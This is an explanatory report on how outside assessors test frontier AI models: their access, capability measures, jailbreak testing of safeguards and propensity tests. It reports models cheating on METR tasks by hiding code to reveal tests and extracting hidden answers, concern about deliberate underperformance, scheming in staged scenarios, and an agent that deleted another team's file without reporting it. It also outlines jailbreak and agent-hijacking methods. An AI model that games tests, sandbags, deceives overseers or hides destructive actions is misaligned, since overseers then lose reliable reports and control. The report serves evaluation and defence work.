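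OpenAI gave the broadest account of its testing. The UK institute received prototype safeguards for GPT-5.5 and unpublished details of how the monitors worked, which helped it look for weaknesses. But OpenAI's outside tests finished only after the company was already using the model widely in-house. METR had early access but chose not to test GPT-5.5 directly, partly because it lacked capacity, so access was not the only constraint.

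The index found no public mention of outside testing before release for the main models of DeepSeek, Alibaba or Mistral. The Chinese developer Z.ai reported such testing for GLM-4.6 in 2025 but said it had commissioned none for GLM 5.

Companies continued to use outside tests of individual models in autumn 2026. OpenAI, for example, had outsiders try to get past GPT-6 Astra's safeguards. The larger change was in how much time and information some outsiders got. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced in November that six of its staff would spend four months inside OpenAI. Four months is much closer to the duration of AAL-2 than the few weeks before a launch are.

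### Why companies limit access, and how they could safely give more

Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing and training, is commercially sensitive. These are good reasons not to publish the material, but weaker reasons not to show it to a few assessors under strict rules, as Anthropic now proposes to do.

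Giving assessors access carries risks. Hurel and colleagues, working with Google's support at RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, consulted 39 experts and rated the risks of each kind of access. A competitor could use even ordinary queries to train a copy of the model on its answers. Log-probabilities can reveal details of a model's size and design. An assessor's records might contain dangerous biological information or a reliable way round the safeguards, and people who test several companies' models could carry know-how between rivals. Some risks are unrelated to security, since longer access also takes up staff time and may delay a launch.

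In the closest precedent, Meta shared its LLaMA model with approved researchers in February 2023, and the full model, including its weights, soon appeared on a public file-sharing network. Most of the other incidents that Hurel and colleagues cite did not involve assessors, and they acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. This evidence is a strong reason not to hand out copies of the weights, but a much weaker reason to limit assessors to a filtered API.

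Fine-tuning is the hardest case. Hurel and colleagues rate the ability to alter a model as the riskiest access of all, while Charnock and colleagues include fine-tuning in AL2, which they consider unlikely to pose significant security risks. The risk depends largely on the arrangement. Letting an assessor alter the model that customers use would be obviously dangerous. If the assessor instead fine-tunes an isolated copy that never leaves the developer's servers, and the developer deletes it afterwards, customers are not exposed to it. The main remaining danger is that someone misuses the copy or leaks what the assessor learned from it.

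Developers can give assessors access to sensitive material without giving up control of it. They can let assessors request activations or run approved experiments through a special API without handing over the weights. For documents, companies can borrow the "clean room" from mergers, where a separate team examines a rival's secrets in a controlled space and takes no part in decisions that could exploit them. Assessors can work on monitored computers at the company's offices. The company can also grant access in stages, show each person only what the current task requires, and set accounts to expire automatically. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, argues that work inside a company can combine deeper access with stronger security.

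Assessors also have to protect their test questions. If a developer keeps them, a later model may be trained on them, and its score would then partly measure memory. Google says it does not log what outside assessors send before a release or what the model answers. OpenAI offers the same on request when it is technically feasible.

A secure enclave, a sealed area of a computer's hardware, could protect both sides by letting an assessor's test run on a developer's model without either side seeing the other's material. Anthropic and the UK institute have tried this with software from OpenMined, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. Charnock and colleagues add that such tools must become more efficient on large computations before companies can rely on them at scale. On-site work and special APIs do not depend on those improvements.

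## Measuring what a model can do

Even an assessor with full access to a model needs a test hard enough to show the limits of its abilities. Assessors measure dangerous ability mainly by setting the model tasks of known length, letting it attack a simulated network, or comparing people who have its help with people who don't. By late 2026, several of the best-known tests were too easy to show the limits of the strongest models.

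### Time horizons

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes with a stated probability. Length is the time a skilled person needs, so the horizon measures difficulty, not how long the model works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

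METR first times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, whom it pays to do each task as fast as they can. They have about five years of experience on average. METR then takes the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that one very slow attempt doesn't distort much. Where it has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its quality checks. The professionals are new to the project, so a two-hour task is roughly what a new employee could finish in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need much less time.

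Next, METR connects the model to a scaffold and adjusts the setup on a small set of practice tasks. It then runs the model six times on each task in a larger set, about 1,000 runs in all, and a program scores the results. Human reviewers check the runs that look like cheating. The whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the length of the task:

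P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log2 h − log2 t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and b determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses the logarithm of task length, each doubling of that length lowers the odds of success by the same factor. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half.

Suppose that a model has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and, for illustration, that b is 0.6. A 64-hour task is two doublings longer than 16 hours, so the chance of success is 1/(1 + exp(1.2)), or about 23%. Setting P to 0.8 gives the 80% horizon, which is about 2.3 doublings shorter than 16 hours, or about 3.2 hours. The same curve gives a 99% horizon of about five minutes. Nobody should rely on this model to finish a task of two working days, because it would fail about half the time. METR does not publish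 99% horizons, because measuring them would require many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result.

Models are also more uneven than the smooth curve suggests. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Among tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, where trying again would not have helped, and had mixed results on the rest.

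### Why the longest horizons are so uncertain

When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended mostly on how METR scored cheating. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic scaffold. In one task, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests that would decide its score. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

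| How METR scored cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The widest interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. METR does not consider any of these figures robust measurements. It relied mainly on the long-term trend and on other test scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model was not far beyond its rivals.

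A few cheating attempts can matter this much because METR has few long tasks. In January, METR (2026) moved to a larger set of 228 tasks, but only 31 of them take a person eight hours or more, and it had timed people on just five of those. By February, METR (2026) considered even the larger set nearly saturated, meaning the strongest models solve so many of the tasks that their scores no longer distinguish them. Since May, it has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

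If 31 tasks each took a person 16 hours and b stayed at 0.6, the formula predicts that a model with a 64-hour horizon would solve about 24 of them, and a model with a 128-hour horizon about 27. Luck alone could easily produce a difference of three tasks, even though the second model can handle work twice as long.

Smaller methodological choices also affect the results. About 15% of the tasks are public, and when METR (2026) excluded them, the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, although its high scores on those tasks seemed legitimate. METR also estimated that correcting errors in the human completion times might lower the strongest models' horizons by about 30%, though anything from no change to a 60% reduction was plausible.

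Longer tasks would help, but paying several professionals for weeks of work on each one is expensive. METR and the research group Epoch AI built MirrorCode, in which an agent has to recreate a complex program without seeing its source code. METR's *Progress Report March–June 2026* (2026) says that current agents can complete MirrorCode tasks that would take people weeks. A program can easily check this kind of work. METR found agents significantly weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary's actions, so success on long, checkable software tasks does not mean an agent can do everything a dangerous plan might require.

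METR has therefore begun to judge the newest models in other ways. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of its hardest software tasks to try to establish an upper limit on its abilities, but could not. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved before, but it occasionally misread subtle instructions and prioritized poorly in an open-ended research task. For Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) relied mainly on one competition-style research task, Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire, and an interview with a researcher. METR thought the model was a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on work that is easy to check, but unlikely to automate AI research fully. That may well be right, but the conclusion depends more on the developer's information than a time horizon does. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update (Kinniment, Shetty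 and colleagues, 2026), also reports that abilities are getting harder to measure.

### Simulated attack ranges

A cyber range is a simulated computer network that a model has to break into by itself. A model can do well on separate hacking puzzles and still fail here, because it has to plan an attack, link many steps and recover when one fails.

The UK's AI Security Institute planted a route for the attacker in The Last Ones, the 32-step range that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete. Counting steps let the institute measure progress before any model finished. It reported that Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. A later version of Mythos Preview then finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and became the first model to solve Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts,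 according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

Zero Energy, the institute's hardest range, has no planted route to guarantee a way in, so the models had to find weaknesses that the designers did not know about. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) describes the range, which imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months building it, with input from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, and experts reviewed the security of the design.

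| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median cost of a success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | About $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | None |

An unrelated technical fault ended a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run by GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools. The institute calls this "original and experimental security research" and had not seen it on its ranges before.

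Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95% confidence, that the true success rate is above about 78%. But all 12 runs attacked the same network, so they show how reliably the model can break into Zero Energy but provide little evidence about what share of real companies it could break into.

Several other conditions limit the result. Besides switching off the models' cyber safeguards, the institute gave the range automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders, so the test cannot show whether the models would have escaped detection or how long they could have kept their access. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the institute intended. They had no login details, but they began roughly where an attacker would be after getting a first foothold. The network was smaller than most corporate networks and had no cloud systems or real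 users, so there were fewer ways in but also less to search.

The setup error weakens any claim about breaking in from outside. It matters less for the claim that the Astra models are much better attackers once inside. That claim is still alarming because criminals often get a foothold by other means, such as tricking an employee. The next version of the range will test attacks from outside and inside separately.

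The institute thinks the result supports OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical" for hacking, because a new kind of attack on a hardened target can meet that threshold. Zero Energy was hardened in its design, but the range had nobody responding to attacks, and many well-defended companies do. The result is strong evidence for the rating, though a test with active defenders would provide stronger evidence.

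The institute had expected Zero Energy to remain difficult for some time, but the models solved it the first time it was used for testing. Success rates no longer distinguish the two Astra models on this range, though cost still does. Some other tests have more room to measure improvement, including Irregular's hacking suite, FrontierCyber, whose Elite tier remains unsolved. The suite asks models to find unknown flaws in real software and hardware. Scores on its Easy problems rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra, and scores on Medium problems rose from 15% to 30%. Astra did better on Hard problems (39%) than on Medium ones, so the labels are an imperfect guide to how difficult a problem is for a model.

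### Trials that measure help to people

A model can't yet work at a laboratory bench, so its danger in biology depends largely on how much it helps the person who does. A human uplift trial measures this by comparing people who can use a model with similar people who can't.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with very little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to use either AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked four hours a day, five days a week, on tasks that together model how to make a virus from its genetic sequence. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their own materials from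 a list. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, helped fund the trial but had no authority over its design.

The main outcome was success in all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) achieved this. The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The trial therefore found no significant effect, but its data are compatible with anything from a large reduction in success to more than a doubling.

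The interval is so wide because hardly anyone succeeded. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Other results point to a modest benefit. In cell culture, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days earlier, and a larger share of it reached 21 of the 22 tracked steps. To make better use of the sparse data, Hong and colleagues combined all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned. It suggests that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This is decent evidence against a very large effect of those models on beginners like these, but it doesn't rule out a smaller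 one.

Later models may help more. Participants used models such as OpenAI's o3, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, and GPT-5 became available only partway through the study. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and materials for the assembly task. Participants also made limited use of them: 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although judging the health of cells is partly visual. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Better models could remove the errors, and more experienced users could get more out of them. Hong and colleagues warn that the results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate.

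The trial also left out some of the work an attacker would face. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials, and some tasks were simpler than the real work. However, an attacker with some training might get more from a model than a beginner can, because they would be better at spotting its mistakes.

By September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 treated the model as having abilities relevant to making known chemical or biological weapons, though not new ones, and Anthropic launched it with expanded biological safeguards. That classification does not measure how much the model helps a beginner, but it shows why a developer cannot rely on a null result for models from mid-2025 to judge newer ones.

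A trial like this is also too slow to inform the decision to launch a particular model. Hong and colleagues published theirs in February 2026, six months after the last session. It is more useful for checking how well cheaper tests predict how much a model helps in practice. The 2025 models did very well on written biology tests, but the trial suggests that those scores overstated how useful the models were to a beginner in a laboratory.

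### Whether the assessors tried hard enough

A failed task is good evidence of inability only if the assessors gave the model a fair chance. Their effort to bring out the model's best performance is called elicitation. A model might fail because the prompt left out something important, because it lacked a tool that any real attacker would have, or because its budget ran out while it was still making progress. The AI Security Institute acknowledges that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

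Assessors cannot prove that better elicitation is impossible, but they can make a reasonable case that they tried hard enough. They can read failed runs to see whether the model lacked the skill or failed because of a faulty tool. They can also raise the budget until scores stop improving. METR adjusts its setup on practice tasks that are separate from the main ones, because tailoring the setup to the main tasks could produce a score that would not hold on others. It also checks afterwards whether the model had enough tokens.

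The developer can help outsiders draw out a model's full abilities, because it usually knows the model best. OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up Codex, its coding agent, for the tests of GPT-5.6 Sol, and shared its own scores on other tests. If an outsider's score is much lower than the developer's on a similar task, a likely explanation is weak elicitation, meaning that the outsider didn't get the model to perform as well as it can.

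Even then, the result applies only to the methods known at the time. A better scaffold can make the same model more capable months after its launch. The institute therefore describes its Zero Energy results as "a floor, not a ceiling". A cautious developer would strengthen its safeguards before a model's measured ability reaches the threshold, and leave a wider margin if the assessors had little time.

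These methods assume that the model is trying to succeed. A model that recognises a test might fail on purpose to avoid restrictions or retraining. Giving it more tokens and better tools would not correct this. The developer could then wrongly conclude that the model was below a capability threshold and deploy it without the safeguards the developer's policy requires.

METR looked for deliberate underperformance when it tested GPT-5 in 2025. It used AI to review the model's written reasoning and concluded that such underperformance was unlikely. The review also found many cases of cheating. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), OpenAI also answered a list of questions about whether the measurements could be misleading, and the answers made METR more confident.

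Reading a model's reasoning is useful as long as the model needs to write it down. In its 2026 audit of four companies, METR found that the most advanced models still relied on written reasoning for hard tasks. A model would therefore struggle to plan an elaborate pretence without writing some of it down. Giving a wrong answer on purpose might take much less planning, so the absence of suspicious reasoning is weaker evidence that a model isn't doing this. Assessors who have permission can also fine-tune the model on solved problems as a separate check.

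Deliberate underperformance matters most when a developer relies on a low score. It cannot undermine the finding that the Astra models solved Zero Energy. But Anthropic's view that Opus 5.5 cannot help make new biological or chemical weapons depends partly on weaknesses the model showed in tests, and would be much weaker if those weaknesses were not real.

### From a test score to the risk of a deployment

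A success rate describes one attempt, but an attacker may be able to make many. If a model has a 23% chance of succeeding at a task, five independent attempts would give it about a 73% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not fully independent, as GPT-5's repeated failures on the same tasks show. On a live network, each failure might also alert the defenders. The risk depends on how many attempts the deployment allows, how much each one costs, and whether anyone is monitoring them.

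Test tasks are also less messy than most real work. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear goals, and the agents it tested did worse on messier ones. Their performance also fell substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic scoring. A model's score may overstate how much it would help a criminal with a messy target, or understate how much it would help a person who steps in whenever it gets stuck.

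The same score can also apply to deployments with very different risks. Thesis9 reports that OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra to the public with tighter safeguards on risky hacking requests. OpenAI intended a more permissive version, still monitored, for a smaller group of approved security users. The Zero Energy result is evidence about the underlying abilities of both versions, but not about the safeguards on either.

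## Measuring whether safeguards hold

To test a model's safeguards, assessors leave them on and try to get dangerous help from the model. A technique for getting past safeguards is called a jailbreak. Given enough time, experts have found one for almost every model they have tested, so a useful test measures how much effort a jailbreak takes and how much the attacker gains from it.

### Stating what the safeguards must do

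A safeguard test needs a stated requirement that specifies which attacker the safeguards must stop, what harm they must prevent, and how much effort they must withstand. For example, a person with an ordinary account and 40 hours must not be able to obtain working code for breaking into a hospital network. OpenAI recommends that assessors match the test to the attacker. Assessors who try only simple prompts learn little about whether the safeguards would stop experts, while those with an unrealistically large budget may overstate the danger.

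A dispute in June 2026 showed why measuring safeguards also requires defining the harm. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5, which runs on the same underlying model as the restricted Claude Mythos 5 but has much stronger safeguards. Three days later the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic, which could not check nationalities in real time, withdrew both for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic replied that weaker public models could do the same, and that the request fell within its safety margin, a range of probably harmless requests that it blocks as a precaution.

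Anthropic has published a list that sorts hacking-related requests into four groups, from prohibited to benign. An assessor can use an agreed list of this kind to tell a serious failure from a harmless one.

The assessor also needs a list of the safeguards, including any classifiers, the smaller AI systems that filter requests and answers. Testing each safeguard separately can show which is weak, but only testing them together shows what an attacker would face. If two filters each miss 10% of attacks, 1% of attacks get past both when their mistakes are independent, but 10% do when the same attacks fool both.

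### Recording the effort needed to break them

Next, experts attack the system as a determined user might. They may disguise a request, invent a context that seems to justify it, spread it over a long conversation, or use software to search for weaknesses. The most serious result is a universal jailbreak. Davies, who leads the red team (the group that simulates attacks) at the UK's AI Security Institute, compares it to a recipe for consistently getting harmful and accurate information.

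Davies (2025) reported in *State of Jailbreaks* that the time his team needed to jailbreak some models had risen from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, which matches the 40-fold difference in the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The team had still broken every system it tested. Getting help with biological misuse took 5 hours, while getting some other harmful content took 10 minutes. More capable models were not much harder to break, which suggests that the gains came from work on safeguards rather than from greater capability.

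By May 2026 the AI Security Institute had found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI supplied. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the red team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot, evidently the same model. Six hours is close to the best result of 2025, but safeguards may still have improved, because the attackers' tools had improved too. In February the institute had published an automated method for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, so an hour of expert work probably achieved more than it had a year earlier.

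Fable 5 seems to have been much harder to break. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, the UK institute, private groups and Anthropic's own staff attacked its safeguards for thousands of hours in total before launch without finding a universal jailbreak. This is a strong result, though a total across many teams isn't directly comparable with one team's six hours.

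The published evidence from CAISI, the US center, is less detailed. Anthropic says that CAISI's researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after a repair and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but it doesn't say how many hours the researchers spent or how many attempts they made. More figures are available for a related problem, agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that someone else's agent will read. NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts. The participants hijacked every model at least once, and some attacks also worked on models they weren't designed for.

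### Comparing models under the same attacks

Hours of expert work are hard to compare between teams, so Timm, Struppek and colleagues ran the same attacks on several companies' models for the research group FAR.AI (*AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). They built 1,000 attacks by randomly combining known methods, and an experienced red-teamer designed another 500. They counted an attack as universal if it worked on at least 75% of the harmful requests in one field, such as biology or hacking. They also estimated how much an attacker with their software would spend to find a universal attack by random search.

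| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-designed attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

The differences are large enough to matter even if the costs are approximate. FAR.AI points out in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that an attacker can try another model if one refuses.

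However, the models that scored zero may still be breakable. Timm and colleagues also found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which the UK institute had already broken. OpenAI had updated its safeguards in the meantime, which may explain part of the difference. But Timm and colleagues also deliberately left out attacks that adapt to a model's responses, while the institute's experts built a custom program to strengthen their attacks.

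### Retesting after a repair

When testers report a jailbreak, the developer usually adds it to the training data or to a filter. The testers should then repeat the old attack and try new variants, because a filter may block only the example it was trained on. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI changed its safeguards after the GPT-5.5 jailbreak, but that a configuration problem stopped the institute from checking the final version. The public evidence therefore doesn't show whether the changes worked.

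For GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that read the model's internal activity for signs of hacking abuse. It then concentrated on training the next model, GPT-6 Astra, to refuse. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of hacking jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This comparison probably overstates the improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from attacker models trying to defeat earlier GPT models, so those models would be expected to score low. To check that Astra had not just learned to recognise familiar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model it had not used in training.

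Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 that blocks the technique in the Amazon report in over 99% of cases, and restored access on July 1. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Assessors should record these false alarms, because a model that refused everything would pass any jailbreak test, and because user complaints give the developer a reason to loosen the classifier later.

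A new model version needs a full retest, not just a check of old failures. The expert-designed attacks included 10 universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 and none for Grok 4.5. But Grok 4.5 did no better than Grok 4.3 in the other four fields, and random search found more universal jailbreaks overall for Grok 4.5 than for Grok 4.3.

### What a clean result proves

If a safeguard has no failures in n independent trials, the 3/n rule gives an upper limit of about 3/n on its failure rate, with 95% confidence. If the safeguard fails on a fraction p of harmful requests, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 10,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 0.03%, or 300 failures in a million comparable requests.

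This calculation assumes that the grader detects every failure. Timm and colleagues checked their automatic grader against human judgements and found that it missed 33% of the real jailbreaks in biology. If a grader misses a third of failures at random, the bound rises to about 4.5/n, or 450 failures in a million when n is 10,000.

The trials must also be independent. Suppose assessors run 10,000 trials by putting 100 questions into each of 100 attacks. If the filter blocks any attack it recognises, whatever the question, those trials count as only 100 independent ones, and the bound is closer to 3% than to 0.03%.

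Test requests must resemble those people will make after release. A bound estimated from English prompts written by biologists is weak evidence about requests in other languages, or about a long task in which each step looks harmless.

Even a test that meets all these conditions cannot give a single failure rate that holds for every attacker, because attackers do not choose prompts at random. They keep the ones that work. Among the attacks on Grok 4.5, 6% of the random ones were universal jailbreaks, compared with 77% of the expert's, although the safeguards were the same.

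An adaptive attacker also needs to find only one universal jailbreak, which they can then reuse or share. The toolkit used in the FAR.AI test can produce more than 100 million different attacks. If a random sample of 1,000 contains no universal jailbreak, then by the 3/n rule up to 0.3% of the toolkit's attacks, or about 300,000, could still be universal.

Even an unskilled attacker can succeed by persisting. If each attempt has a 0.03% chance of success, 1,000 independent attempts give a 26% chance of at least one success. OpenAI therefore also tests Astra against attackers that adjust to its answers, and counts the defence as successful only if it holds in every attempt. The 3/n bound is still useful for accidental failures in ordinary use, and for attackers who have only the methods used in the test. For more inventive attackers, a record of how hard skilled people tried to break the defence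 is better evidence.

### From a failure rate to a risk

To estimate the risk from misuse, an assessor can multiply four quantities:

expected harm = attempts × chance of getting through × chance that the help makes the difference × harm of a successful attack

An attempt here means one person's whole effort, which may include many prompts. The values below are invented to show the method.

| Quantity | Example | What outsiders can know |
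|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 2,000 | Mostly a guess; the developer sees only those it detects |
| Chance of getting through | 1% | Measurable for a stated attacker and set of attacks |
| Chance that the help makes the difference | 1% | Partly measurable in trials with volunteers; a guess for real attackers |
| Harm of a successful attack | $50 million | A guess based on past attacks |

In this example, 20 people a year get through, the help turns failure into success for an average of 0.2 of them, and the expected harm is $10 million a year. But the guesses could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. The expected annual harm is $100,000 with 200 attempts and a 0.1% chance that the help matters, and $1 billion with 20,000 attempts and a 10% chance. A better safeguard test would barely narrow this range, because most of the uncertainty comes from the other inputs.

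The formula is more reliable for comparisons. If new safeguards make attackers a tenth as likely to get through and nothing else changes, the expected harm from that model also falls to a tenth, whatever the formula's other values are. Total harm may fall by less, since some attackers will switch to a weaker model.

The formula can also mislead if its quantities depend on each other. People who are good at getting past safeguards may also be good at using what they obtain, in which case multiplying two averages would understate the risk.

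The dispute over Fable 5 was largely about whether the model's help made a difference. The Amazon researchers had shown that a person could get past the safeguards, while Anthropic argued that anyone could get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic's draft severity scale for jailbreaks, which runs from 0 to 4, reflects this argument. It rates how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. A jailbreak that offers nothing beyond existing tools scores 0, whatever its other ratings. Anthropic gives the example of Log4Shell, a severe software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbroken model that could find the flaw before then would have been dangerous, but today any scanner detects it.

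That is a reasonable way to set priorities, but the rating depends on which other tools the assessor uses for comparison. Anthropic did its own comparison for Fable 5 and had a strong commercial interest in the result. An outside assessor could repeat the comparison by giving the same tasks to other public models.

### Evidence after release

A test result becomes less reliable after launch because people invent and share new attacks and the developer changes the safeguards. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a very broad biology filter and later rewrote the filter's rules to let more harmless requests through. The change may have been sensible, but tests run before launch did not cover the new filter. The UK institute's work on OpenAI's biological safeguards suits this problem better because the collaboration is ongoing and OpenAI does not tie it to a single launch.

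Usage records can replace some of the guesses in the risk calculation. They show how often people seem to seek dangerous help, which requests the testers had not thought of, and whether banned users come back with new accounts. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for Fable 5 so that it can investigate jailbreaks, which somewhat reduces customers' privacy. It also invites outside researchers to report jailbreaks and is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. OpenAI has a similar response programme.

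Records of detected misuse leave out whatever the monitoring missed. An assessor could estimate how much was missed by planting harmless imitations of attacks. If the monitors catch 80 of 100 imitations and flag 40 real cases, the true number of real cases may be about 50. It will be higher if real attacks are harder to detect than the imitations.

Incident reports come from victims, police and researchers, so they can reveal failures that the developer's monitors missed. They can also show that people acted on a model's help, which a laboratory test cannot. But investigators may never learn that an attacker used AI, or which model. A rise in reports is still a good reason to retest the safeguards.

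### Models with published weights

These methods mostly stop working once a developer publishes a model's weights, because users can then remove the filters and the refusal training, and repeat attacks as often as they like without anyone seeing. Davies found open-weight models about 15 times easier to break than closed ones, and the gap may be larger if an attacker can retrain the model.

Assessors should therefore assume that a capable attacker will remove the safeguards, and measure what the model can do afterwards. They retrain it with a realistic budget, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, then repeat the capability tests. They record the effort as the computing power, data and skill that the retraining took. The risk calculation then puts such an attacker's chance of getting past the safeguards close to 100%, so the decision to publish the model depends mainly on how much its help would add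 to what is already available.

Open models also limit how long safeguards on closed models can keep dangerous abilities from attackers. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. If that gap persists, safeguards can delay attackers' access to a given level of hacking ability by only about that long. Defenders can use those months to find and fix the flaws that the ability would expose.

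## Measuring how a model tends to behave

Capability tests measure what a model can do when it tries, so they don't predict whether it will do harm that nobody asked for, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. Two models with the same hacking score may act very differently when they can finish a task only by cheating. So once a model can do serious harm, assessors also have to measure its propensity, meaning how often it does such harm unasked and in what circumstances.

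### Ways of looking for misconduct

In a staged scenario, testers give the model a task, a reason to misbehave and an opportunity to do so, then record what it does. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) describes several. In one, the model privately fills in a survey that will determine what powers it gets in a later deployment. The testers then ask for a copy for an "AI Safety Review Board", which will refuse the powers if the answers look too power-seeking. The testers can prove that the model deceived the board if its answers in the copy differ from those in the original.

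The instructions given to a model can affect the result as much as the model does. In *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*, Apollo Research compared an early version of Claude Opus 4 with the released one. The released version schemed half as often when the prompt gave no goal, but there was no significant difference when the prompt strongly pushed the model towards a goal. METR (2026) also believes that a scaffold's prompts can influence how often a model cheats.

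Each staged scenario covers only one situation. Automated audits cover more by having one AI model play the user, and sometimes the tools, in many conversations. Another model scores the transcripts, and people check the worst ones. Such an audit can find failures that nobody thought to write a scenario for, but it depends on the scoring model's judgement. The safety firm Gray Swan automates a fixed set of tests instead. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the firm's cheating test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of cases and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In one case, an agent told to free up space in a shared cache deleted a large file that another team was still using and did not report it.

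The action alone doesn't show whether the agent knew that someone needed the file. Its written reasoning might, which is why assessors ask to read it. If they have access to the model's activations, they can also train a probe, a small classifier that checks the activations for signs of something such as lying. A probe works even if the model writes nothing down, but it may have learned to detect some other feature that its training examples of lying had in common.

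Assessors can also search records of training and real use for misconduct that no one set out to provoke. These records show what the model did in the settings that matter, but assessors cannot choose which opportunities to misbehave it had.

### Apollo's four claims

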